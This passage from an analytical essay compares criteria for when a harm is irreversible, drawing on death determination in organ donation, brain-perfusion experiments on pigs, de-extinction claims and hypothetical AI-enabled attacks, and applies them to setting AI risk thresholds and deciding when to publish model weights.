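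Let *X* be the original arrangement of those structures and *Y* the physical state of the brain after the damage. If only one *X* could have led to *Y*, a good enough technology could recover *X* by examining *Y*. If many different arrangements would all have ended in the same *Y*, no technology can determine which of them was there. Information theorists write the remaining uncertainty as *H*(*X*|*Y*), which is zero when *Y* determines *X* and grows as more arrangements become possible. Better instruments can measure *Y* more accurately, but they cannot restore a distinction that the damage has erased, so improvements in medicine do not change whether someone is dead by this criterion.

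Merkle developed the criterion to defend cryonics, the practice of preserving bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death* (Blog of the APA, 2024) describes Alcor, in Arizona, as the oldest and best-known cryonics organisation. Hershenov notes reports that existing methods damage cells in a way that would make revival impossible. On Merkle's criterion, such damage would not necessarily mean that the person is dead, because later technology might make it possible to work out from the damaged tissue how the cells had been arranged.

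Nobody can apply the test at a bedside, because neuroscientists do not know exactly which structures store a person's memories and so can't say when the last of them has gone. Merkle's criterion also needs some limit on how much information a person can lose and survive, since most people who recover from a stroke have lost some.

"In principle" is also hard to define. Many physicists think the basic laws never destroy information, so the smoke and ash from a cremation would still, in theory, determine how the brain had been arranged. By that standard, almost nobody would ever die. Merkle's defenders can limit the test to what a realistic process could recover, but judging which processes are realistic depends on technology. It is also unclear whether the information has to be in the brain. If a sufficiently detailed scan on a hard drive counts, a person could go from alive to dead because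 somebody deleted a file, and a fact outside the person would again determine whether they are dead.

Even perfect information might not be enough to bring a person back. Hershenov discusses Peter van Inwagen and Eric Olson's view that reassembling someone's atoms would make a duplicate, because the new body's structure would come from the engineers rather than from the old body's own biological processes. Hershenov has doubts about this view, but if it is correct, a person can be beyond recovery even while all their memories are still readable.

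### Organ donation after the heart stops

In hospitals, the choice between the readings matters most for organ donation. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may not remove vital organs from a living patient. Organs deteriorate quickly without blood, so surgeons want to start as soon as the patient is dead.

*Donation after cardiocirculatory death* (Joffe, Carcillo and colleagues, 2011) describes how organ donation works when death follows the planned withdrawal of treatment. The patient, or someone acting for them, decides to stop life support, often because of a severe brain injury. Staff then raise the possibility of donation. If the family agrees, the team may give drugs such as heparin, which prevents clots, and place tubes in the large blood vessels of the groin. Doctors then withdraw life support and wait. The patient does not become a donor unless circulation stops within an hour or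 two. Once it stops, a doctor watches for a further two to ten minutes and declares death, and surgeons begin to remove the organs.

The wait varies. *The ethics of donation and transplantation* gives two minutes in Pittsburgh, five in Canada and 20 in Sweden. In *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation*, Delmonico (2010) discusses a team in Denver that waited three minutes before taking one infant's heart and 75 seconds for two others.

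The wait is meant to ensure that the heart will not restart by itself, but it does not rule out that doctors could restart it. Den Hartogh accepts that after five minutes, or even considerably longer, restarting the ventilator would bring back breathing and circulation in some patients, perhaps many. So on the relative reading, at least some donors seem not to be dead when the surgeons start.

Bernat answers that doctors may declare death once loss of circulation is permanent, meaning that circulation will not return by itself and nobody will restore it. The loss then "quickly and inevitably becomes irreversible". Waiting another hour would not affect the donor, who has refused resuscitation, but it would ruin the organs. Doctors declared death this way long before transplants. When a patient who has refused resuscitation dies on an ordinary ward, nobody uses a defibrillator to check whether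 the heart can be restarted.

Delmonico, a transplant surgeon, reports Bernat's point that every irreversible loss is permanent, but a permanent loss may be reversible. The first claim holds as long as technology doesn't change. If "irreversible" means that no technology known today could reverse the loss, a body preserved until a cure exists could recover from an irreversible condition.

The philosopher Don Marquis tested the permanent reading with a case that Joffe and colleagues quote. Joe has a heart attack next to Fred, a doctor, who could save him with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Fred does nothing because Joe is his rival, and Joe's heart never starts again. If permanent loss of circulation is death, then Joe was dead as soon as he collapsed, and Fred did nothing wrong, since nobody has a duty to resuscitate a corpse. Marquis considers this absurd because Joe was still alive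 when Fred chose not to save him.

A defender can reply that donors differ from Joe because they, or people speaking for them, have decided against resuscitation, whereas Fred had no such permission. This reply is close to Tomlinson's view. It explains why Fred acted wrongly and the transplant team did not, but not how permission could affect whether someone is dead. In another of Marquis's cases, a doctor could save a bleeding Jehovah's Witness with a transfusion, but her representatives refuse. The doctor would naturally say afterwards that her condition had been reversible. Marquis adds that fine china is still fragile even if it would be wrong to break it.

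Robert Truog, a doctor and critic of current practice, describes three patients in the same physiological state: a donor whom doctors have declared dead, a person receiving CPR, and a child whose parents agreed to donation but change their minds at five minutes and demand resuscitation. The third case is especially awkward for the permanent reading, because whether the child was dead at four minutes seems to depend on what the parents say at five. *Death, unity, and the brain* adds that the test can be self-fulfilling, since deciding not to intervene makes recovery less likely.

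Bernat has a better reply, which is to give up the claim that death consists in permanent loss. Joffe and colleagues quote him describing permanence as a proxy for irreversibility and the declaration of death as "a compromise on biological reality". On this view, Joe was alive when he collapsed and Fred should have helped him, but doctors may declare a donor dead a little early because the result is certain and nobody is worse off. Joffe and colleagues object that this confuses a prognosis with a diagnosis. A man who depends on a ventilator and has asked doctors to turn it off is certain to die, but he is still alive before they do. This objection seems right about the word "dead", but it doesn't show that waiting longer would benefit the donor. People who care mainly about that benefit may not mind the inaccuracy, provided the families know about it.

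Den Hartogh tries to keep the dead donor rule without changing what "irreversible" means. He proposes that the law should count people as dead when they have irreversibly lost both consciousness and the ability to breathe unaided. Restarting a ventilator would not restore that ability, because a patient on a ventilator is not breathing unaided. In the terms used for the substation, he has changed the restoration standard *S* but not the available actions *A*. He admits that this definition is a stipulation and defends it by appealing to what people want the rule to protect. Doctors must still show that consciousness cannot return, and for this they rely on the severity of the injury and the effects of several minutes without blood flow.

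### How long doctors need to wait

Every account that relies on the waiting period depends on how long a heart can be stopped and still restart by itself. For years the standard answer was 65 seconds. Joffe and colleagues traced that figure to five studies from 1912 to 1970, covering 108 patients. Only five of those patients were reported to have had their heart's electrical activity recorded for more than two minutes after the heart stopped. One study described a 25-year-old woman whose heart resumed a slow rhythm after two and a half minutes.

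In at least 32 published cases, circulation also returned after doctors had stopped CPR, from a few seconds to 33 minutes later. Most of the timings are unreliable. In six cases with continuous electrical monitoring and observation, the heart restarted after five to seven minutes. These cases may not apply to organ donors, who usually receive no CPR. One hypothesis is that air trapped in the lungs during CPR stops blood from returning to the heart, which recovers when the pressure falls.

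In a much better later study, *Resumption of Cardiac Activity after Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Measures*, Dhanani, Hornby and colleagues (2021) observed 631 patients in 20 intensive care units in Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands after doctors withdrew treatment. They had usable recordings of heart activity and blood pressure for 480 patients. In 67 of those patients, or 14%, the heart became active again after at least a minute without a pulse. The activity usually lasted only seconds, and the longest gap before it resumed was four minutes and 20 seconds.

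A five-minute wait is only 40 seconds longer than the longest gap in that study, and a two-minute wait is too short to exclude every restart. Den Hartogh argues that a judgement of irreversibility doesn't require complete certainty, which seems reasonable here because a few seconds of heart activity is very different from recovery. But the study covers only what happens when doctors don't intervene. It supports the waiting period on the permanent reading and on Hershenov's, but it doesn't show that ECMO would have failed.

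### Experiments on pigs

In 2019, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues at Yale published results from BrainEx, a system that pumps an oxygen-carrying fluid through an isolated brain. They connected the brains of 32 pigs from a slaughterhouse to the system four hours after death and ran it for six hours. Blood vessels responded to drugs, cells consumed oxygen and glucose, and immune cells reacted to inflammation. Nerve cells in slices of the tissue fired when the researchers stimulated them with a current.

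BrainEx did not restore the coordinated electrical activity that would suggest perception or consciousness. The fluid contained a drug that dampens nerve-cell firing, and the scientists were ready to use anaesthetic if organised activity appeared. The experiment therefore can't show whether such activity would have returned without the drug, but it showed that many brain cells remain capable of working hours longer than most people had assumed.

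Three years later, Andrijevic, Vrselja and colleagues tried a related system, OrganEx, on whole pigs. They stopped the hearts of anaesthetised animals, left them for an hour at body temperature, then connected some to OrganEx and others to ordinary ECMO for six hours. OrganEx restored circulation more fully than ECMO and reduced cell damage in the heart, liver, kidneys and brain. The hearts showed electrical activity and some ability to contract. The researchers found no organised electrical activity in the brain, but nobody has fully explained why some pigs moved their heads and necks when injected with dye.

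Neither experiment reversed the death of a brain in the sense the Act requires. The presidential commission that recommended the Act in its 1981 report distinguished an organ's functions from activity that may continue in its cells, and only functions count. By that distinction, BrainEx restored activity rather than function. Molina Pérez warns that the medical literature does not define the two terms clearly and often uses them interchangeably, so a future experiment could produce a result that is hard to classify.

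The circulatory criterion is more sensitive to changes in technology. If a version of OrganEx ever worked in human patients an hour after cardiac arrest, many people whom doctors now declare dead after five minutes would not count as dead on the "known technology" reading until much later, even though their bodies would be no different from those of patients today. On the permanent reading, nothing would change for a donor who had refused treatment, and on Hershenov's reading, nothing would change for anyone, because OrganEx is outside help.

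### Restarting circulation in a donor

Surgeons already restore circulation in some organ donors after a doctor has declared death. In normothermic regional perfusion, they block the arteries that lead to the brain and use a pump to send warm, oxygenated blood through the other organs. They may supply only the abdomen or also the chest, in which case the heart may start beating again inside the donor. The organs recover from the period without blood, and surgeons can check how well they work before removing them.

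This is hard to reconcile with a declaration of death that relied on permanent loss of circulation. Bernat, whom Delmonico quotes, wrote that if an ECMO machine supplied the donor's whole body, it would "retroactively negate the death determination", because the loss would no longer be permanent. Blocking the arteries to the brain prevents that, but Delmonico considered it unacceptable in 2010 because the surgeon would be actively causing the brain to lose its function. The American College of Physicians raised similar concerns in 2021 and called for a pause in the practice.

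Defenders say that circulation matters only because the brain needs it. If so, blood flowing through the liver is irrelevant as long as none reaches the brain. The 2025 British code of practice supports the general idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the code treats loss of circulation as evidence of death because it destroys brain function, and accepts that a patient has died once blood flow to the brain has permanently stopped. American law does not clearly support the idea, because the American Act makes loss of circulation a separate criterion for death without specifying an organ. A lawyer could therefore argue that a donor whose heart is beating again no longer meets the circulatory criterion, and that nobody has tested whether the donor meets the brain criterion.

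An attempt to update the Act might have settled this. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for American states, set up a study committee in 2020. One proposal was to replace "irreversible" with "permanent" and to require the loss of particular brain functions instead of all of them. In 2021, more than 100 scholars signed a statement that supported revising the Act but opposed a proposed revision. The commission paused the work in September 2023 without agreement. The American Academy of Neurology nonetheless used "permanent" in its 2023 guideline. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that cites work from 2026 still gives the 1981 wording as the American legal standard, and says it is unsettled whether permanence is enough when doctors determine death by testing the brain.

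Public trust in organ donation suffered for a different reason in 2025. That July, the US health department reported on 351 cases at one organ procurement organisation in which donation was authorised but not completed. It said at least 28 of the patients might not have been dead when procurement began. If the department is right, these were failures to examine patients properly, and a better definition of "irreversible" would not have prevented them.

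### What death is and when to act

Hershenov wants a fixed criterion for death, so that a body's condition alone settles whether someone has died. But he thinks surgeons should not remove organs if doing so would prevent a reversal that technology makes feasible now or is likely to make feasible soon, even though the patient is dead by his definition. Since death can be reversed on his view, a declaration of death is not enough to permit organ removal.

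Browne (1983) would leave the concept of death as indeterminate as it is now and write clear rules about "what can be appropriately done to whom when". Baruch Brody and Amir Halevy likewise suggested separate lines for separate purposes, such as donating organs and stopping treatment. But a family might struggle to understand that their grandmother counted as dead for donating a kidney but not for a life insurance claim, and hospitals need terms that staff will not mix up. Separate rules therefore work best when only one of them uses the word "dead".

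The same division is less confusing for other harms, because people have fewer settled expectations about them. An official could record that every copy of a land register is gone, which stays true whatever software anyone later invents, and consider today's means of repair when deciding how urgently to act. Hershenov's objection to outside facts is also weaker for these harms, because a death is plausibly a change in one body, while the harm from a lost substation falls mainly on people elsewhere.

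Marquis's case of the two rivals does apply here. If a company's duty to repair a loss ended once the loss was permanent, the company could end the duty by refusing to repair it. A rule about when to act therefore has to be based on what the company could do, just as Fred's duty to Joe depended on whether CPR would have worked, not on whether Fred meant to try it.

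## How each criterion treats recovery from harm

If a company must repair a loss, someone has to decide when the repair is finished. Engineers can say that a machine is running again, but whether this undoes the harm depends on the restoration standard *S*. People need to agree on *S* before they can ask whether a later recovery shows that the harm was wrongly judged irreversible.

### What counts as recovery

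Suppose a fire destroys a village school. Builders could restore the same state by putting up an identical building. The village could regain an equivalent function by teaching the children in a new building of a different design. An insurer could offer compensation by paying parents for the lessons their children missed. An identical school would also serve the same function, so anything that meets the same-state standard also meets the functional one. Compensation is a separate standard, because the village can get its school back without anyone paying for the missed lessons.

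The United Nations has a legally non-binding standard for harm to people, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which its Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the commentary, available in Shift's *Pillar 2*, companies judge the severity of a human rights impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". In *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the United Nations defines irremediability as "any limits" on restoring victims to a position "at least the same as" the one they had before the harm, or an equivalent one. Money counts only to the extent that it can achieve this.

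On this definition, compensation is one of the available actions *A* for restoring what was lost, not a separate standard, and it works only for some losses. A $5,000 payment fully compensates a shopkeeper who lost $5,000 of frozen food, but no payment can bring back a widow's husband. The UN uses "remedy" more broadly, to include apologies, fines and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. A company can therefore owe a remedy in this sense even for an irremediable harm, which is sensible because otherwise the worst harms would create no duties.

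Under the UN's test, an impact needs only one of the three characteristics to count as severe. Harm to a few people can qualify if they can't be restored to their earlier situation, whereas the AI Act's infrastructure heading requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible. Taken literally, the UN's phrase "any limits" on restoring people would cover nearly every harm. The UN avoids this by treating severity as relative, so a company compares its impacts with one another and deals with the worst first.

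Companies should also prioritize impacts that delay would make irremediable. The UN gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers. At first the employer could give them their jobs back, but after a long delay they may have moved away to find other work. The harm becomes harder to reverse even though no technology has changed, because some of the actions in *A* were available only for a limited time.

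The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has adapted the UN's variables for AI in its *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). This voluntary guidance for companies and public bodies, known as HUDERIA, defines reversibility as the possible "reparability or restoration for affected persons to their pre-impact situation or equivalent". A later passage uses "similar or equivalent", which is slightly more lenient than the UN's "at least the same as". For example, someone who regains most of the movement in an injured hand is in a similar situation to before, but not the same one.

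HUDERIA treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on the effort needed to overcome the harm. Assessors should expect that effort to vary with people's age and position in society. Suppose an AI system wrongly flags two people for benefit fraud. One clears her name in an afternoon of phone calls, while the other, an 84-year-old man with no internet access, goes without payments for months. HUDERIA's criterion is relational, so the same error can be easy to reverse for her and hard to reverse for him. Assessors consider each impact separately for each affected group, so the two cases don't have to receive the same assessment. Governments are still adding to the guidance. In February 2026, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) announced approval of the first supporting resources, which help users collect information about a system's context.

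Neither definition includes a time limit. A company could therefore call an impact remediable because it expects to restore the people affected in fifteen years, although the UN's rule about delay suggests it shouldn't.

### Whether a recovery proves the verdict wrong

If "irreversible" means physically impossible to undo, a single recovery shows that the loss was never irreversible. Suppose officials declare a loss irreversible in March and somebody undoes it in May. The recovery was physically possible in May, and the laws of nature were the same in March, so the officials were wrong when they made the declaration.

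Under a technology-relative criterion, the officials may have been right. Their March verdict is about the actions available in March, and a verdict in May would be about those available in May, so the same harm can be irreversible in March and reversible in May. The two verdicts seem to conflict only if officials leave out the dates. Similarly, a river might have been impossible to cross by car in 1900 but possible in 1950, after engineers had built a bridge.

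A claim that a loss is permanent covers all future time. If officials said in March that nobody would ever undo a loss, and someone undid it in May, their claim was false when they made it, however good their evidence was. Such a claim is also much easier to refute than to confirm, because as long as recovery remains possible, it might still happen later.

Under a list of facts, the March verdict still holds if the entry describes an event. "Attackers encrypted every copy of the register" is still true after someone decrypts the register. An entry that describes a condition, such as "no readable copy exists", stops applying once there is a readable copy.

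An official can reach a mistaken verdict without being careless. If she had searched every office for a backup and found none, she could reasonably call the loss permanent, even if researchers proved her wrong in May. A regulator deciding whether to punish a false report should look at what the official knew in March.

Because *A* includes long plans, the technology-relative criterion can count a loss as reversible before anyone knows how to reverse it. Officials could have paid cryptographers in March to look for a flaw in the encryption. If the cryptographers would have found one by May, then on a literal reading the loss was reversible all along. To avoid this, a rule-writer has to exclude plans that depend on a discovery nobody has yet made. Otherwise, the verdict in March depends on what researchers find later, and the criterion loses its main advantage over permanence.

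Recovery by luck is harder to classify than recovery by invention. Suppose the police find the key on a server they seize in May. The key existed in March, and the police already knew how to seize a server, but they didn't know where this one was. Den Hartogh treats irreversibility as a fact about what the available means could achieve. On that view, the loss was reversible in March, because a raid on the right building would have worked. But nobody at the hospital could have acted on that fact. A rule meant to guide decisions could count only plans that people had good reason at the time to expect to succeed. Under that rule, the loss still counts as irreversible in March, though this classification now depends partly on the evidence people had.

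### One incident, assessed on day 2 and day 90

The four criteria give different results for the following hypothetical incident. Attackers use a stolen AI model to break into the networks of a grid operator and a hospital. They destroy the transformers at a substation and encrypt the hospital's patient register, which has no backup. Two patients who depend on ventilators at home die in the power cut. The attackers then publish the model's weights.

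The grid operator restores power in three weeks with a mobile spare transformer, but the permanent replacements will take 18 months. On day 70, security researchers find a flaw in the attackers' software that lets the hospital recover its key. Assessors classify each harm on day 2, when the AI Act's shortest reporting deadline could fall, and again on day 90.

The harms are undone only when, respectively, people's homes have power, the substation has permanent transformers, the register is readable, both patients are alive, and no outsider holds the weights. The fixed criterion's list has four entries: the destruction of a high-voltage transformer, the encryption of every copy of a health register, a death, and the publication of a model's weights. Under the technology-relative test, a harm is reversible if the country's institutions can undo it within one year, at any cost, without new discoveries.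 The table gives the correct verdicts in light of everything that happened. Where it gives only one verdict, that verdict applies on both days.

| Harm | Physical impossibility | Technology-relative | Permanence | Listed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of electricity supply | Reversible | Reversible | Not permanent | Not listed |
| Destroyed transformers | Reversible | Irreversible | Not permanent, if the replacements arrive | Irreversible |
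| Encrypted patient register | Reversible | Day 2: irreversible. Day 90: reversible | Not permanent | Irreversible |
| Two deaths | Probably irreversible | Irreversible | Permanent | Irreversible |
| Published weights | Reversible | Irreversible | Almost certainly permanent | Irreversible |

Only the technology-relative verdict on the register changes between day 2 and day 90. Officials who called the register irreversibly lost would be right on day 2 and wrong on day 90 by that test. They would be right on both days by the list, and wrong on both days by the physical test and the test of permanence.

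The physical test gives the least useful answer for the weights. It counts their publication as reversible because nothing in physics prevents someone from finding and wiping every copy, but no regulator knows how to do that. The test also classifies the register as reversible on day 2, when doctors cannot check whether a patient is allergic to penicillin.

On day 90, the list still classifies the register as irreversibly lost, even though doctors are reading it again. The entry is acceptable as a record of the attack, but it misdescribes the hospital's current state. The registry could keep the entry and add the date of recovery.

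The technology-relative test also classifies the destroyed transformers as irreversible on day 90, even though the town has had power for more than two months. This result depends on the one-year limit, and a two-year limit would reverse it. The classification is still useful because the town now relies on a single mobile unit and would lose power again if that failed. An assessor would need to report both the restored supply and the destroyed equipment to avoid hiding this risk or implying that people still had no power.

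The permanence column contains no mistakes only because someone filled it in with hindsight. On day 2, the hospital has to decide whether to rebuild its records by writing to family doctors and repeating tests, without knowing whether researchers will find a flaw on day 70. It knows that nobody can read the register with existing tools, which is reason enough to start rebuilding. That decision is right even though some of the work will turn out to be unnecessary.

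All the criteria give roughly the same result for the deaths, because the dispute over resuscitation concerns the first minutes or hours after a heart stops, and both assessments are made much later.

Separate verdicts on each loss are better for planning repairs because they show which losses can still be repaired. A regulator might still prefer a single verdict for the whole incident. Khan and Prithula suggest this approach when they note that loss of life can make infrastructure damage irreversible. Under it, the two deaths would make the entire power cut irreversible, even though the supply was back on day 21. This gives proper weight to the deaths, but a regulator who needs one overall grade can base it on the worst of the separate verdicts.

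### When a system recovers and the people do not

On day 70, the patient register meets the strictest restoration standard, since every record is exactly as it was before the attack. Suppose a woman had a scan the week before the attack that showed a small tumour. Her doctors could not open the file for ten weeks, and by then the tumour had spread. Restoring the file has not restored her earlier chance of a cure.

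Conversely, if the researchers had found no flaw but the hospital had repeated every important test within a few days, the register would have been lost but most patients would have been fine. Under the UN and HUDERIA definitions, reversibility depends on whether the patients are restored to their earlier situation. The AI Act's infrastructure heading seems to protect the service instead, so the hospital's loss would count as reversed once staff could use the register again.

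With harm to information, one kind of recovery is often possible without the other. Duseja lists false stories produced with AI among the outcomes after which restoration may be impossible. Deleting such a story repairs the website but does not change what its readers already believe. Khan and Prithula similarly write that technicians may be able to restore a hacked computer's data from a backup but not undo the surveillance that the breach made possible.

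The two kinds of recovery also have different deadlines. If the home ventilators had batteries that lasted four hours, the two patients needed electricity within four hours. A bakery might have survived three weeks without power if its insurer paid promptly. The mobile transformer therefore arrived in time for the bakery but far too late for the patients. A rule-writer choosing *T* for a power cut could base it on how long people can go without electricity before they suffer losses that restoring power would not repair. That would be a better basis than the usual delivery time for a transformer, because it depends on what people need.

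Recovery does not settle who was at fault either. Khan and Prithula compare eleven ethical theories and find that they disagree about how much reversibility matters. For a utilitarian, a reversible harm is easier to justify because the loss is smaller. In duty-based ethics, an impermissible act stays impermissible even if someone undoes all the damage. If the developer had left its weights on a poorly protected server, it would have been just as careless whether or not researchers later found a way to recover the register. A law could reduce the damages the developer owes for the register after day 70 while keeping any penalty for carelessness.

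### The dispute over the dire wolf

People can agree on what was restored and still disagree about whether it counts as recovery. In April 2025, Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. According to NPR's *A biotech company says it has bred three pups* (2025), the company's scientists studied DNA from a fossil tooth and an ear bone, then made 20 edits to a grey wolf's genome, 15 of which reproduced exact dire wolf variants. Domestic dogs carried the embryos, and three pups survived.

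The pups do not meet the same-state standard, and Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, accepts this. She says that nobody can bring back an animal identical to an extinct one and describes the pups as "grey wolves with 20 edits" (Live Science, *'Our animals are gray wolves'*). According to Scientific American, Colossal's findings suggest that gray wolves and dire wolves share 99.5% of their DNA. A geneticist quoted by Live Science puts the remaining half a percent at about 12.2 million differences, so the company changed roughly one in 600,000 of them. Most of the remaining differences may have little visible effect, but nobody can check this against a living dire wolf.

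Colossal told NPR that its goal was "restoring the functional traits and ecological role of lost species", which is an equivalent-function standard. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's experts on wild dogs, rejected the claim on both counts in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025). The group found no evidence that the pups differ physically from grey wolves and resemble dire wolves. Mammoths and giant ground sloths, which dire wolves hunted, are also extinct, and grey wolves now fill the dire wolf's ecological niche. The group concluded that the animals are neither dire wolves nor adequate proxies for them.

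Colossal largely agrees with its critics that grey wolves now fill the dire wolf's ecological role, and adds in a document defending the project under the IUCN's guidelines that ecological replacement is not its primary goal. It calls the pups "proxy dire wolves" and presents them mainly as a way to test gene editing for the benefit of living species. It also points to four critically endangered red wolves that it has cloned with related techniques. These benefits might justify the project, but they resemble compensation, because they offer something valuable without restoring anything that disappeared with the dire wolf.

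Colossal can still claim success because it uses its own standard. Deseret News' *Something to howl about* (2025) reports that the company defines de-extinction as producing an organism that resembles an extinct species and is genetically similar to it, by reviving its core genes. That standard doesn't require the animal to have an ecological role or belong to a self-sustaining population. A company spokesperson told Live Science that species are "ultimately a human construct", and biologists do use several definitions of a species. But if the party responsible for a recovery also chooses the standard, it can choose one it already meets. After the hospital attack, a developer could likewise declare the register restored once the hospital had a new database with the same layout and half the patients. A threshold should therefore specify *S* before any harm occurs, and somebody other than the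 developer should write it.

Colossal's dire wolf project would still fall far short of a standard that required a self-sustaining population. The company announced two more pups on 1 December 2026, bringing the total to five. According to UNIAN's *Scientists have created two genetically modified wolves*, all five come from the cells of two male grey wolves, although Colossal's head of animal care thinks 50 genetically diverse founders would be ideal. Four of the animals are male, and the fifth looks female but has XY chromosomes and no working ovaries, so they can't breed with one another. Colossal has no plans to release them. IBTimes UK's *Dire Wolf Revival Sparks Debate* reports that the company nevertheless maintains they represent a form of de-extinction.

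The dispute also shows how easily people mix claims about permanence with claims about current technology. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, the zoologist Philip Seddon, who chaired the IUCN group that wrote the guidelines on proxies, said that "for now extinction really is forever". Taken literally, "for now" and "forever" conflict. He presumably meant that nobody can reverse an extinction with present methods, which would still be true of 2025 even if a company bred a genuine population of dire wolves in 2060. If he meant that the dire wolf will never return, breeding that population would prove him wrong.

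## Setting a threshold while remedies improve

A risk threshold that counts only harms beyond present methods of repair covers fewer of them each time engineers or doctors learn something new.

Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any AI model that creates more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of a country irreversibly losing its hospital records. A company has a model that would help attackers, and assessors put the chance of a successful attack at 1 in 200. In 2026 nobody could recover the records afterwards, so the release would break the rule. By 2029 hospitals keep offline copies that would let them rebuild the records after nine attacks in ten. Under a technology-relative criterion, the chance of an irreversible loss falls to 1 in 2,000, and the rule allows the release of the same model. Under a fixed list that includes "encryption of a national health register", the chance is still 1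 in 200 and the release remains forbidden.

Better remedies can also raise capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues suggest that developers find the capability at which risk becomes unacceptable by using risk models, which trace the steps from what a model can do to the harm that follows. If remedies reduce that harm, risk becomes unacceptable at a higher capability, and developers can build stronger models before they have to add safeguards.

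People who favour technology-relative criteria think a rule should work this way, because the hospitals are safer in 2029. People who favour fixed criteria fear that companies will rely on remedies to release dangerous models, and that the remedies will then fail. Which side is right depends on the remedy.

### What a faster vaccine changes

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to develop, test and supply vaccines, treatments and diagnostics within 100 days in a future pandemic, according to GloPID-R, an alliance of research funders. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Ensuring Global Pandemic Preparedness* counts the 100 days from the declaration of an international health emergency, and people have usually fallen ill by then.

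In a hypothetical attack with an engineered virus, 100 people have died by the day of the declaration, and the total doubles every 20 days until everyone has a vaccine, which stops the deaths at once. About 3.3 million people die if that takes 300 days, and 3,200 die if it takes 100. The faster vaccine saves more than three million lives, but the 3,200 deaths are still irreversible, and a death toll in the thousands is still severe by OpenAI's definition. To keep the total below 1,000, everyone would need the vaccine by about day 66.

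The expected number of deaths has fallen by 99.9%, but each death is as irreversible as before. A threshold based on the number of deaths can reflect this improvement, while one based only on whether the harm can be undone gives the same result for both vaccines. OpenAI's "irremediable" test is harder to apply, because society could avert the later deaths but not the earlier ones, and the company doesn't explain how to judge the two together. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes separate precautionary principles for irreversible harm and for catastrophic harm. The vaccine example is a good reason to keep them separate, since the vaccine makes the catastrophe much smaller without making any death reversible.

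The 100-day vaccine is also still a goal. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) tracks progress towards it, and ANRS's summary of the January 2026 findings, *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission*, says the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* reports that research funding has fallen for most pathogens and that most candidate products have not got past phase 1, the first stage of human trials. A developer that assumed a 100-day vaccine in its 2026 risk assessment would be relying on a remedy that does not exist.

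A threshold that moves with vaccine development requires someone to keep measuring that development, but evidence about progress may become scarcer. According to IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, the secretariat's mandate ends in 2027, and governments have yet to agree on a lasting way to monitor preparedness.

### When a remedy justifies a looser threshold

Loosening a threshold is easiest to defend when a remedy has already worked in conditions like those of the expected harm. The hospitals' nine-in-ten success rate might come from accidental failures, such as fires and faulty disks, whereas attackers would look for the offline copies first. If the hospitals recovered from only half of attacks, the chance of an irreversible loss would be 1 in 400, which would break the regulator's rule.

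Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat this as a general problem with AI agents. They work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They define recoverability as the chance of detecting harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. An attacker can reduce both by deleting logs and by acting faster than the people making repairs. The same attacker also makes harmful actions more likely and widens their reach. In one simulation, the expected loss was 2.1 times the figure obtained by estimating likelihood, severity and reach separately and multiplying the averages. The parameters are illustrative, so the 2.1 does not describe any real system, but the fact that the error is an underestimate matters for anyone who relies on a remedy's average success rate.

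Several developers may also count the same remedy in their assessments. If a country has three spare transformers and five developers cite them, each assessment may be correct for a single attack that destroys three transformers. But two such attacks in the same month would leave the country short of spares. The regulator would have to add up the demands on the stock, because no single developer can see them all.

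A remedy also needs to last as long as the danger. If a developer loosens the safeguards on a hosted model because a vaccine factory has opened, it can tighten them again if the factory closes, unless it has published the model's weights. Attackers also improve, so a vaccine method that works against the viruses of 2026 may not work against those designed in 2032. Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's model of a contest between attackers and defenders, removing a dangerous ability from an agent's reach protects against every later attacker, while detection has to keep up with attackers' growing skill.

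A developer's own forecast of a remedy is the weakest reason to loosen a threshold. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds can give companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates, and nobody can check a forecast of future medicine before the release. Forecasts can still help a government decide which remedies to fund and a developer decide how long to wait.

### The value of waiting to find out

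In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why waiting can be worthwhile. Sunstein (2008) describes their example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it after learning that the timber is worth more, but they cannot restore a logged forest after learning that people valued it more. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should reduce the expected benefits of logging to reflect the lost option to preserve the forest.

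The OECD credits the same idea to Claude Henry, who also published in 1974. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher later gave three conditions under which the reversible choice has an option value: costs and benefits are uncertain, that uncertainty may fall over time, and at least one alternative is irreversible.

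Publishing a model's weights while scientists are still testing a remedy can meet all three conditions. Suppose publication now brings benefits worth 100 and carries a 10% chance of harm. The harm costs 2,000, or 100 if the remedy works, and the remedy has a 50% chance of working. The expected value of publishing now is

100 − 0.1 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 2,000) = −5

If the developer waits a year, the benefits fall to 90, but tests reveal whether the remedy works. If it does, publication is worth 90 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. If it doesn't, publication would be worth 90 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110, so the developer keeps the weights private and gets 0. The expected value of waiting is

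0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40

All of that value comes from learning. If a developer waited a year and learned nothing, publishing would have an expected value of −15, so the developer would do better not to publish.

With a probability *p* that the remedy works, publishing now is worth 190*p* − 100 and waiting is worth 80*p*.

| Chance that the remedy works | Publish now | Wait, then publish only if it works | Better choice |
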